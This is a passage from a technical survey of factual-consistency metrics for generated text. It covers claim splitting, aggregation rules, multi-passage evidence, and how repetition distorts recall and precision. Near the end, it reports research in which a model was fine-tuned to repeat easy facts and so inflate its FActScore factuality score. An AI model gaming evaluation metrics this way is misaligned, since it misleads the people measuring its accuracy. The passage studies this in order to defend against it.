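Kamoi and colleagues then ran the same classifiers on whole claims and on split claims. The figures below show the chance, in percent, that a supported claim scores higher than an unsupported one.

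| Test data | Smaller model, whole | Smaller model, split | Larger model, whole | Larger model, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 79.2 | 83.3 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| VitaminC, 500 longest claims | 80.2 | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| PAWS, 500 longest claims | 83.7 | 86.1 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 86.7 | 89.7 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

Splitting helped in seven of the eight comparisons, and it helped the smaller model more. The team had chosen long claims from VitaminC and PAWS because these had more to simplify. They combined the scores with the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, instead of the minimum, which they found too sensitive to mistakes by the splitter or the classifier. The harmonic mean gives low scores extra weight without letting a single one decide the result.

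In an earlier study, Glover and colleagues found that splitting summary sentences into smaller units lowered balanced accuracy on the six datasets of the SummaC benchmark. With a few well-matched source sentences as the premise, accuracy was 76.1% for whole summary sentences and 73.3% for the smaller units. With a single source sentence as the premise, it was 75.1% and 71.4%. Whole summaries also did worse than summary sentences, with 72.3% against 76.4% when the premise was the full document. However, the study produced the smaller units by applying rules to a parser's output, so they may have been worse than subclaims written by a language model.

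*MiniCheck* used a language model to split claims into subclaims, and passed a claim only if every subclaim passed. GPT-4's results barely changed and results for specialised checkers were mixed, while running the checks cost two to four times as much. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports slightly worse results under the same rule. It attributes the decrease to minor subclaims that are hard to verify, because any one of them can cause an otherwise supported claim to fail.

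Srikanth and Rudinger tested the same rule on 1,000 pairs from SNLI, using six language models. Each model labelled the whole hypothesis and then each subclaim. The researchers combined the subclaim labels into one verdict, which was entailment if the premise entailed every subclaim, contradiction if it contradicted at least one, and neutral otherwise. All six models did worse this way, by 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.5% on whole hypotheses to 81.9%. SNLI hypotheses are so short that splitting them does little to simplify the task, and each extra judgement can introduce an error.

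The contradiction part of this rule isn't strictly valid either. If a source says that a bridge carries trains or pedestrians but not both, "It carries trains and pedestrians" contradicts the source even though each half alone is neutral. This doesn't affect a metric with only two labels, because the claim is unsupported either way.

The experiment did show that disagreement between a model's label for the whole hypothesis and its subclaim labels can signal an error. GPT-4o's labels were consistent 89.6% of the time when its whole-hypothesis label was correct and 74.8% when that label was wrong. For the smaller Llama 3 model, the figures were 88.2% and 41.2%. A metric could therefore run both checks and send the cases where they disagree to a person.

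### Splitting needs evidence for each part

The results may be mixed because splitting helps only if the checker also finds the right evidence for each subclaim. Eliav and colleagues instructed language models to split a claim, look for evidence for each part, label each part as entailed, contradicted or neutral, and accept the claim only if every part was entailed. They tested eight models on three datasets of text written by language models. The instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.76 points for the four reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and by about half that for the four standard models.

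To see which instruction was responsible, the team added them one at a time on 100 examples from each dataset:

| Instructions | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the claim | 71.00 | 82.62 | 68.75 |
| + split it | 71.12 | 80.50 | 68.25 |
| + use three labels | 73.12 | 79.50 | 72.25 |
| + find evidence for each part | 74.50 | 83.12 | 71.62 |

Splitting alone lowered the average across the three datasets from 74.1% to 73.3%. The full set of instructions raised it to 76.4%. The samples are small, so differences of about one percentage point may be noise.

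A manual analysis of two models' reasoning supports the same conclusion. With the instructions, the models produced about three subclaims per claim instead of 1.6. Soundness barely changed, at 0.96 for one model and 0.98 for the other, and completeness rose slightly, to 0.92 and 0.95. The largest change was in the share of subclaims for which the models found the right evidence, or correctly found none, which rose from about 0.70 to at least 0.97.

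Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this explanation directly. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 subclaims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled each one. Splitting significantly improved a language model's verdicts when each subclaim came with its own evidence. When the prompt repeated the evidence for the whole rumour after every subclaim, splitting gave no improvement and often made the verdicts worse. Wrong subclaim labels also carried over into the final verdict, but an "unverified" label did much less damage than a confident but wrong one. Deciding whether a rumour is true isn't quite the same as checking a summary against its source, but both depend on matching each part to its evidence.

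### How the size of the unit changes the mean

A mean over subclaims depends on how finely the splitter divides a statement, even if every verdict is correct. The splitting can also affect the verdicts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers don't necessarily perform best on the smallest claims a splitter produces.

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*. A news article reports that a man with measles had died, that the examination hadn't established whether measles was the main cause, and that an inquest would open. A one-sentence summary states that he died of measles, that an inquest has opened, and that the examination failed to establish how he caught the illness. An ordinary split produces five subclaims. The article supports one of them, so the summary scores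 1/5. The team's own method scores it 7/12.

QASemConsistency breaks a sentence into question–answer pairs, each linking a verb or event noun to one participant or detail. "The man died of measles" becomes "Who died? A man" and "How someone died? From measles". The article supports the first pair but not the second, whereas checking the sentence as a single subclaim would mark all of it unsupported.

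The smaller units locate errors more precisely, but 7/12 isn't necessarily a better measure of support than 1/5. Three of the five unsupported pairs come from one mistake, the idea that the examination was about how the man caught measles. The method counts that mistake three times, under "failed", "establish" and "examination", because the sentence uses three words for the same event.

People found these small units fairly easy to judge. Three annotators labelled each of 3,098 pairs from summaries, biographies and search-engine answers. Their agreement ranged from 0.67 to 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators who had earlier marked unsupported words in the same kind of summaries reached only 0.35. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns, the source supported some of their pairs but not others.

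The share of supported pairs also tracked people's overall preferences. On 37 pairs of summaries, differences in this score correlated at 0.73 with annotators' judgements of which summary was more consistent with its source, compared with 0.11 for scores based on marked words. On 16 pairs of biographies, ordinary subclaims did about as well as the new method (0.67 against 0.71), and the sample was too small to show which was better.

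Automatic checkers are less accurate on the small units. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 70.4% on summaries, 78.0% on biographies and 76.3% on search-engine answers. GPT-4o, the best model tested, reached 75.7%, 82.4% and 79.2%. A sentence has 6.3 of these pairs on average, so taking the minimum would be a poor way to combine their verdicts. If a checker had a 78% chance of passing each supported pair, independently of the others, a fully supported sentence with six pairs would pass only 23% of the time.

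### Whether human labels follow the strict rule

Researchers usually choose between aggregation rules by comparing metrics with human labels. This works only if the annotators applied the rule that the benchmark assumes. Most summarization benchmarks define a summary as unfaithful if any sentence in it is unsupported, but they often have just one label per summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether those labels follow the definition.

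They had five open-weight language models judge every sentence of every summary in four benchmarks. For each summary, they took the minimum and the mean of the sentence verdicts and correlated each with the benchmark's label. If the labels were strict and the judges perfect, the minimum would match the labels exactly and the mean would do worse. Each cell below gives the correlation for the minimum, then for the mean.

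| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

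The mean did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks. A small gap doesn't show that labels are strict. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean was ahead by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from a lenient rule that accepts a summary if at least half its sentences are faithful.

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one wrongly flagged sentence lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but the mean only slightly. The team therefore calculated the error rate above which strict labels would correlate better with the mean. This limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On the other two benchmarks, strict labels would correlate better with the minimum at any error rate below 50%. An annotator then labelled the sentences of 100 summaries by hand. The judges'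 estimated error rates ranged from 10.0% to 28.6%, and each was under the limit for its benchmark.

These estimates are uncertain. On AggreFact-CNN, the 95% confidence intervals for all five judges have upper bounds between 22% and 26%, above the 17.5% limit. On AggreFact-Other, the annotator discarded 54% of the sampled sentences because they were fragments or unclear, which left only 28.

HaluEval's labels don't record anyone's overall impression of a summary, because its 10,000 "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries that came with the news articles and the "unfaithful" ones are altered versions. Its result therefore suggests that many reference summaries contain unsupported material, not that annotators average. The two benchmarks with the most consistent results are thus weak evidence about how people label.

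For direct evidence, the team read up to 25 summaries per benchmark that were labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. They also repeated the whole analysis at the sentence level, on two datasets in which people had labelled individual sentences. They split each sentence into about five subclaims and looked for subclaims that all five judges rejected.

| Dataset | "Faithful" items flagged by all five judges | Errors confirmed on review |
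|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% of summaries | 10 of 13 flagged sentences |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% of summaries | 22 of 28 flagged sentences |
| DiverSumm | 7% of summaries | 5 of 10 flagged sentences |
| HaluEval | 14% of summaries | 24 of 27 flagged sentences |
| TofuEval | 13.9% of sentences | 4 of 10 sentences |
| MSumBench | 9.8% of sentences | 5 of 10 sentences |

Many of the confirmed errors are small details in otherwise correct sentences. One sentence in TofuEval cites Resolution 20-0386 where the source has 21-0386. Another, in MSumBench, says a resolution passed unanimously, but the source records only that "the ayes have it".

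For every judge, the mean of the subclaim verdicts correlated better with the human label than the minimum did, by 0.105 to 0.160 on TofuEval and 0.029 to 0.099 on MSumBench. These datasets test annotators' habits better than HaluEval does, because people labeled their sentences. But reviewers confirmed only nine of the 20 flagged sentences they checked, so mistakes by the splitter and the judges probably explain some of the gap. The study shows that sentences labeled "faithful" can contain real errors, but it doesn't establish how often annotators average over subclaims.

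### How a lenient metric can come out ahead

If the labels forgive small errors, a benchmark penalises a metric for catching them. Suppose that a benchmark labels 80 summaries faithful and 20 unfaithful, and that 12 of the 80 contain an unsupported sentence. A perfect strict checker passes 68 of the 80 and fails all of the other 20. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{68}{80} + \frac{20}{20}\right) = 92.5\%$$

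A checker that overlooks the same 12 errors as the annotators scores 100% and would rank first, even though it is worse at the task as the benchmark defines it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou conclude that agreement with such labels measures how well a metric matches human behaviour, not how well it detects unsupported content.

Lenient labels complicate some of the evidence against splitting. *MiniCheck* tested its all-must-pass rule on the collection that AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-Other come from, so some of the true errors that splitting exposed may have counted against it. The same could have happened on TofuEval, where all four standard models that Eliav and colleagues tested scored lower with the splitting instructions. But all four reasoning models scored higher with them on that dataset, so lenient labels can't be the whole explanation.

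### Making strictness a setting

The minimum, harmonic mean and ordinary mean are all cases of one formula, the power mean. Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, proposes using it so that developers can choose how strict a metric should be. For positive scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an exponent $p$,

$$M_p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p} \quad (p \neq 0)$$

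At $p = 0$, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the scores. Lower exponents give more weight to the worst score. The table applies five exponents to two sentences with three subclaims each. In the first sentence, a classifier gave the subclaim about the footpath a score of 0.05. In the second, the source supports all three subclaims, but unusual wording lowered one score to 0.40.

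| Exponent | Rule | Scores 0.98, 0.97, 0.05 | Scores 0.98, 0.97, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\infty$ | minimum | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| 0 | geometric mean | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 1 | ordinary mean | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| $+\infty$ | maximum | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the minimum wrongly rejects the second sentence and the ordinary mean wrongly accepts the first. The harmonic and geometric means get both right. Kamoi and colleagues wanted this kind of compromise from the harmonic mean, although it is easy to find other scores for which the harmonic mean gives the wrong verdict.

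Meshkov's metric doesn't use classifier probabilities. A language model gives each subclaim one of five verdicts, with weights of 1.0 ("Fully"), 0.9 ("Mostly"), 0.7 ("Partially"), 0.3 ("Minor") and 0 ("None"). The developer sets a "temperature" $T$ between 0.1 and 1, which determines the exponent:

$$p = -8 + 20.25 \cdot \frac{T - 0.1}{0.9}$$

A temperature of 0.1 gives a result close to the minimum, 0.5 gives the ordinary mean, and 1 gives a result close to the maximum. The metric then multiplies this result by $(1 - f)^{1.5 - T}$, where $f$ is the share of "None" verdicts.

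The temperature $T$ is a less gradual setting than it seems. The exponent is negative whenever $T$ is below about 0.46, and at every temperature in that range a single "None" verdict, which has a weight of 0, pulls the whole score down to almost 0. The score also depends heavily on whether the judge chooses "None" or "Minor", the two lowest verdicts. At $T = 0.5$, the Alder Bridge sentence scores 0.44 if the judge calls the footpath subclaim "None", but 0.77 if the judge calls it "Minor". "Minor" is meant for unconfirmed statements that share some words with the source, and the footpath subclaim does share the name of the bridge.

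Meshkov compared the metric with human ratings of 172 news summaries. Its best correlation was 0.667, at the lenient setting of 0.9. RAGAS, an existing tool that takes the ordinary mean of yes-or-no verdicts, reached 0.676, but the difference wasn't significant. Replacing the power mean with the ordinary mean lowered the new metric's correlation by only 0.004, while removing the penalty for "None" verdicts lowered it by 0.057. The power mean is a convenient way to express a preference for strictness, but little evidence shows that it improves agreement with people. The lenient setting's success also doesn't show that lenience is right, since the human raters may have forgiven small errors.

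### Which rule to use

The minimum suits decisions about individual statements where one error is unacceptable, such as whether to show a drug dose without human review. It needs an accurate classifier and a splitter that rarely invents subclaims. Developers should measure how often fully supported statements fail, with separate rates for short and long statements. If too many fail, a person can review the rejected subclaims. Switching to the mean would also reduce false alarms, but it would let real errors through.

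The mean suits comparisons of how much of each system's output the source supports. The comparison is fair only if the same splitter processes every system's output, because the measles summary can score 1/5 or 7/12 depending on the split. A system can also raise its mean by adding supported facts without removing its errors. If the Alder Bridge answer added two more facts from the source, its score would rise from 2/3 to 4/5 even though it still contained the unsupported footpath claim. Reporting the number of unsupported subclaims alongside the mean shows that such errors remain.

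The harmonic mean, or another power mean with a low exponent, is better for ranking statements by classifier scores that are informative but noisy, for instance to decide which a person should check first. Developers should set the exponent using examples from their own application in which people have judged every subclaim, because someone who gives a whole text a single label may already be averaging over its subclaims.

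For longer texts, a metric can take the minimum subclaim verdict within each sentence, then average these minimums over all sentences. The result is the share of sentences that the source fully supports. A ten-sentence answer with the footpath error in one sentence would score 0.9, and the metric could still identify the sentence and subclaim that failed.

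## Searching the source when evidence is divided or repeated

Many metrics, including SummaC, test a statement against each piece of the source and keep the highest entailment score. This method rejects a supported statement when the evidence is split between two pieces, because neither piece entails the statement on its own. It can also accept an unsupported statement when many pieces resemble it, because each comparison is another chance for the classifier to wrongly return "entailed".

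### Why metrics keep the highest score

Keeping the highest score stops irrelevant pieces of the source from outweighing the relevant evidence. Laban and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores of the source sentences and averaged the results over the summary each time. Balanced accuracy was 72.1% with the maximum, 62.8% with the mean and 55.7% with the minimum.

The best size for the pieces depends on the classifier. Laban and colleagues also varied the size while testing one summary sentence at a time, with these balanced accuracies:

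| Source cut into | Classifier trained on MNLI | Classifier trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| nothing smaller than the whole document | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| paragraphs | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| pairs of sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| single sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting the source into small pieces made a large difference to the first classifier but almost none to the second. Laban and colleagues recommend single sentences, but note that this can fail when a summary sentence combines facts from several source sentences. Using pairs of sentences solves only part of the problem, because if sentences 1 and 2 form one piece and sentences 3 and 4 form the next, the classifier never sees sentences 2 and 3 together.

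### When no single piece is enough

*Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) gives a constructed example of divided evidence in which the statement is "Capital of CountryA is CityA".

| Premise | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| CityA is a capital city. | 0.030 |
| CityA is a city of CountryA. | 0.117 |
| Both sentences together | 0.632 |

The highest-score rule returns 0.117, so the statement fails at any ordinary threshold. The same two sentences score 0.632 when joined, and the statement passes at a threshold of 0.5. A strict classifier should arguably return neutral even for the joint premise, because CityA could be the capital of a province, as Munich is in Germany. But the increase shows how much the score depends on whether the classifier receives both sentences at once.

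A second example is a question about the football position that the manager of Tianjin Quanjian once held. The expected answer is "Captain". One passage identifies the manager as Fabio Cannavaro, and another says that Cannavaro was a captain. The best score from a single passage was 0.115, and the two passages together scored 0.842.

Splitting the statement into subclaims doesn't solve this kind of problem, because the claim about the capital is already a single fact and still needs both sentences to support it.

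*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) measures the same failure in systems that retrieve passages to answer questions. It tests how well an entailment score separates passages that contain needed evidence from distracting ones, on a scale where about 0.5 is chance. On questions that one passage can answer, separation was 0.951. On questions that need several passages, it never exceeded 0.67, even when the classifier received the correct answer. Supplying both needed passages together, however, raised it from 0.664 to 0.881. Longer premises don't explain the gain, because length had the opposite effect.

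The paper proposes splitting the question rather than the answer. The question of what position the manager once held would become two sub-questions, who manages the club and what position that person held. Testing a later passage against its own sub-question raised the score from 0.546 to 0.840. Scores stayed above 0.8 as the chain grew, at 0.848 for two steps, 0.849 for three and 0.804 for four. These figures measure how well a system filters passages before it writes an answer. A metric that checks finished statements would have to derive the intermediate question from the statement itself.

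### Choosing which pieces to join

Joining every piece recreates the whole document, so a metric must select the pieces that belong together. Schuster and colleagues use the classifier itself to do this. They test the statement against each sentence, then join the sentences with the highest entailment scores and those with the highest contradiction scores into one premise and test the statement against that. They run this final test twice, once with the entailing sentences first and once with the contradicting ones first, and average the results.

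The second test also lets the classifier weigh a supporting sentence against a contradicting one, which the highest-score rule can't do. But it runs only if at least one sentence has already scored above a threshold for entailment or contradiction. Schuster and colleagues set this threshold at 0.5 when they had no data for tuning. The two sentences about CityA scored 0.030 and 0.117 for entailment, so the method wouldn't join them unless one passed the threshold for contradiction. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that testing single sentences doesn't directly support reasoning across several, but say that this rarely mattered in their applications, where most sentences stood on their own.

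Alt and colleagues found that their NLI model ranked evidence poorly when a claim needed several sentences. They also tried an incremental version of their method, but it did worse than ranking all the sentences at once. A classifier is poorly suited to finding partial evidence if it gives that evidence a low score.

Yang and Huang therefore group passages before the classifier sees them. Their method has five steps:

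1. Cut the retrieved documents into chunks, and drop questions, opinions and other non-factual sentences from the answer.
2. Represent each chunk as an embedding, and link two chunks if the distance between them is no greater than the average distance.
3. Find the shortest path between every pair of chunks, and count how many of these paths use each link.
4. Starting with the busiest links, merge the chunks at either end into groups of at most 1,024 tokens.
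5. Test the answer against each group as a joint premise.

The busiest links tend to connect clusters of similar chunks, so the method merges across them first. A passage about a football club and one about its manager's playing career may not be very similar, but such a link can put them in the same group.

The method then replaces the maximum with a weighted sum. If $e_k$ is the entailment score for group $k$ and $\tilde r_k$ is its share of the total relevance, the final score is

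$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde r_k\, e_k$$

The answer passes if $S$ is above 0.4. A weighted sum depends less on a single outlier, but it needs a good relevance model. Suppose one group entails the answer with a score of 0.84 and all the others score 0.05. If that group has 70% of the relevance, $S$ is 0.60 and the answer passes. If it has only 40%, $S$ is 0.37 and the answer fails.

Yang and Huang tested the method on questions that each require exactly two documents, and paired each question at random with a correct or incorrect answer. The table shows accuracy on the hardest set, where the wrong answers combine correct facts incorrectly.

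| Classifier | Alone | With grouped passages |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 50.2% | 66.9% |
| DeBERTa-base | 54.7% | 78.3% |
| ModernBERT-large | 52.0% | 75.2% |
| AlignScore-Large | 49.9% | 70.6% |
| MiniCheck | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| TrueTeacher (11 billion parameters) | 81.1% | 80.2% |

On their own, five of the seven classifiers performed close to chance. MiniCheck started much higher and gained less, perhaps because its training data includes facts that take two sentences together to support. TrueTeacher, the largest model, didn't benefit.

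The gains come from the whole pipeline, not only from joint premises. Removing the grouping step from the HHEM version lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 63.1% (the paper gives both 82.4% and 82.7% for the full version). Removing the scoring step lowered it further, to 59.4%, although the paper describes grouping as the main source of the improvement.

The method also did badly on text generated from data tables. It was tested on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with marked errors, and scored by F1, which combines the share of errors a checker finds with the share of its flags that are correct. It scored 85.8 for question answering and 73.7 for summaries, but 41.0 for text generated from tables, where a checker that flagged every response would have scored 78.3. Yang and Huang suggest that embedding distance is a poor guide to which cells of a table belong together.

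### When many pieces resemble the statement

Suppose that the source never mentions a footpath on the Alder Bridge but has many sentences about the bridge, its railway lines and a path along the river. None of them supports "The Alder Bridge carries a footpath". If the classifier wrongly returns "entailed" for each such sentence with probability 0.05, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "entailed" among $m$ sentences is

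$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - 0.95^{\,m}$$

| Similar sentences | Chance that the statement passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

These figures are calculated from an assumed error rate, not measured on any metric. To keep the overall rate at 5% with 20 independent sentences, the classifier could be wrong on each sentence only about 0.26% of the time.

Assuming that errors are independent exaggerates the problem when the sentences are near-copies, because a classifier that misreads one sentence will probably misread another with almost the same wording. With 20 identical copies, the chance of at least one error stays at 5%. With four different sentences that each appear five times, it is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. Real sources fall somewhere in between, and rewording adds more risk than copying does.

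Repetition also helps some supported statements pass. If a classifier recognises a supporting sentence 80% of the time, three differently worded versions raise the chance of at least one correct "entailed" label to 99%, again assuming independence. A repetitive source therefore makes the metric more likely to pass both supported and unsupported statements.

Schuster and colleagues warn that a false match can also hide a contradiction. If one source sentence says that the bridge has no footpath, but a neutral sentence wrongly gets an entailment score of 0.9, the claim still scores 0.9 under the highest-score rule.

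Repetition can still affect the result when a sum replaces the maximum. For example, if one sentence contradicts a claim with a score of 0.9 and an equally relevant one weakly supports it with 0.3, the relevance-weighted formula of Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues gives an entailment share of 0.3 out of 1.2, or 0.25, and the verdict is "Contradict". If the weak sentence appears four times, the share rises to 1.2 out of 2.1, or 0.57. This exceeds the system's cut-off of 0.52, so the verdict changes to "Support" although the source contains no new evidence. Copies can also shift SummaC-Conv's score, because its histogram counts every source sentence.

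### A stress test on long documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) examined how the highest-score rule behaves on real long sources in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*. They tested AlignScore, MiniCheck, BARTScore, both versions of SummaC, and UniEval, which scores a text by answering questions about its quality. The summaries came from three collections: 260 of science fiction stories, 351 of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 long answers to questions about computer science papers. The sources averaged about 6,100, 10,800 and 14,700 tokens respectively.

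For each summary sentence, the team retrieved a fixed number of the most similar source sentences and joined each one with its neighbouring sentences to form a snippet. They scored the summary sentence against every snippet and kept the highest score, then averaged these highest scores across the summary.

GPT-4o first rewrote the summaries in seven ways meant to leave the facts intact: it paraphrased them, simplified them, replaced words with synonyms, used a less varied vocabulary, introduced logically equivalent negations, condensed them, or inserted an unrelated sentence from the source. A reliable metric should give nearly the same score before and after. All six metrics' scores changed to some extent. MiniCheck's changed least overall, while AlignScore's and BARTScore's dropped noticeably on legal texts. MiniCheck and UniEval both had trouble with negations.

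The negation results are hard to interpret because some of the rewrites changed the facts. In one of the paper's examples, the original summary says that data-driven neural solvers "learn from observations of fluid dynamics", and the rewritten version says that they do not. A lower score for that sentence would be correct. The team checked the rewrites with an NLI model and found few contradictions for the other six types, but more for negation.

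The team then varied the number of neighbouring sentences, using snippets of one, three or five sentences. The table shows the average scores for the original summaries at each snippet length.

| Metric | Science fiction | Legal | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.10 / 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.36 / 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.15 / 0.21 / 0.27 |
| MiniCheck | 0.11 / 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.47 / 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.17 / 0.15 / 0.15 |
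| SummaC, simple version | 0.11 / 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.36 / 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.14 / 0.18 / 0.20 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.22 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.22 / 0.23 / 0.25 |
| UniEval | 0.67 / 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.73 / 0.74 |
| BARTScore | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.15 / 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.02 |

AlignScore's average on legal texts rose from 0.36 to 0.64, while the two SummaC scores barely changed. Much of this difference probably comes from how each metric processes a snippet. SummaC splits its source into sentences, so a wider snippet only gives it more single sentences to search. AlignScore can process several neighbouring sentences together, so it can combine evidence that SummaC would test separately.

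Mujahid and colleagues take the higher scores to mean that most metrics use the extra context well. That is plausible, since people wrote the summaries and most of the sentences are presumably supported. But a wider snippet also contains more text that could lead a metric to wrongly label a sentence "entailed", which would also raise the average.

### Claims that resemble much of the source

The same study also tested whether scores depend on how much of the source a claim resembles. For a summary sentence $s$ and a source $D$ with $n$ sentences, the team averaged the cosine similarity between the embedding of $s$ and the embedding of every source sentence:

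$$\text{Sim}(s, D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\mathbf{e}_s, \mathbf{e}_i)$$

They then grouped the summary sentences by similarity and averaged the scores in each group. Scores fell consistently as similarity rose on legal texts, and fell less on science fiction. The declines were sharpest for AlignScore and BARTScore, more gradual for SummaC, and smallest for UniEval and MiniCheck. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that the high-similarity sentences are general statements that condense material from many parts of the source, so their evidence is divided and no single snippet supports them.

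On the computer science questions, the trend reversed for many metrics, most clearly for UniEval and MiniCheck. Claims that resembled more of the source got higher scores. Each source consists of several papers, and the team suspects that the similar sentences are the same claim repeated in different papers.

That explanation fits the highest-score rule, but the similarity measure can't confirm it because it averages over all the source sentences. A ten-sentence source has an average of 0.5 if every sentence has a similarity of 0.5 to the claim, but also if five sentences nearly repeat the claim at 0.9 and the other five are unrelated at 0.1. In the first case, the claim might be a broad summary with no clear support anywhere in the source. Counting the sentences above a high similarity, such as 0.8, would tell the two cases apart.

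The study also had no human labels for whether the source supported each summary sentence, so a change in score doesn't show that the metric made an error. The lower scores on legal texts could mean that the metric wrongly flagged supported claims, or that the summaries made general claims that go beyond the source. The higher scores on the computer science papers could come from more chances to find real support or more chances of a false match.

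### How a repetitive reference answer distorts recall

Repetition causes a different problem when a metric measures recall, the share of the reference content that an answer covers. Suppose a reference answer reads, "The Alder Bridge opened in 1932. Its opening took place in 1932. The bridge has been open since 1932. It carries two railway lines. It is 400 metres long." The first three of these five sentences state the same fact.

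| Answer | Recall over sentences | Recall over distinct facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the opening date | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| Gives the railway lines and the length | 2/5 | 2/3 |

Counting sentences makes the first answer look better, although the second covers twice as many facts. Every entailment verdict here is correct, so the error comes entirely from the denominator.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, try to avoid this by merging duplicates before they count. Their NLI-based metric extracts small statements from the answer and from a set of background texts, and removes background statements that are irrelevant to the question. It then tests pairs of statements for entailment. If two statements entail each other, directly or through a chain of other statements, the metric treats them as one.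 With $A_{\text{in}}$ as the merged background statements that the answer covers and $A_{\text{out}}$ as those that it misses, the score is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A_{\text{in}}|}{|A_{\text{in}}| + |A_{\text{out}}|}$$

Merging is only as reliable as the entailment verdicts. "The bridge carries two railway lines" entails "The bridge carries trains", but not the reverse. If the classifier wrongly accepts the reverse too, the metric merges the two statements, and an answer that mentions only trains gets credit for the number of lines.

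Testing all these pairs also takes a lot of computation. With 10 statements from the answer and 30 from the background texts, the metric makes 600 comparisons between the two sets and another 870 within the background texts, for a total of 1,470.

In a blind check of 50 outputs, an annotator found that this NLI-based metric's lists of covered and missing statements were entirely correct in 48% of cases, compared with 66% for a version based on questions and answers and 88% for a language model that compared the texts directly. One wrong statement made the whole output count as wrong. The NLI version's most common error was marking a covered statement as missing or a missing one as covered, probably because it compared each statement out of context. Duplicates were a bigger problem for the question-and-answer version. The NLI version's low score therefore mostly reflects wrong verdicts, and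 merging duplicates remains a sound idea even if this pipeline wasn't very reliable.

Repetition in the answer can inflate recall too. A measure that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2024, as described by Dejl and colleagues, divides the number of supported facts in an answer by a target number $K$, up to a maximum of 1. If the metric doesn't remove duplicates, an answer can reach the target by repeating one supported fact $K$ times. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) instead divides the number of unique input claims that appear in the answer by the number of claims in the input. Repeating a claim in the answer then doesn't raise the score, although the input list must also be free of duplicates.

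### How repeated subclaims inflate precision

Precision is the share of an answer's subclaims that the source supports. Suppose an answer states the supported opening date of the Alder Bridge in five different ways and then adds an unsupported claim about a footpath. Its precision is 5/6 over subclaims but 1/2 over distinct facts.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that language models can raise their factuality scores by repeating easy facts. They fine-tuned a Mistral model to write biographies this way and scored them with FActScore, which splits a text into subclaims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. The original model's biographies scored 54.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%. In another test, the team falsified about half of the supported facts in a set of biographies and then added repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies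 scored higher than the clean ones.

CORE is a filter that sits between the splitter and the checker. It gives each subclaim a weight and selects the set with the highest total weight, subject to the rule that no selected subclaim may entail another. It also requires the original sentences to entail a set proportion of the selected subclaims, which limits errors by the splitter. The weight is higher for surprising subclaims, using a model's estimate of how likely the subclaim is given trivial facts such as "this is a person":

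$$w(c) = \min_{h}\; -\log p(c \mid h)$$

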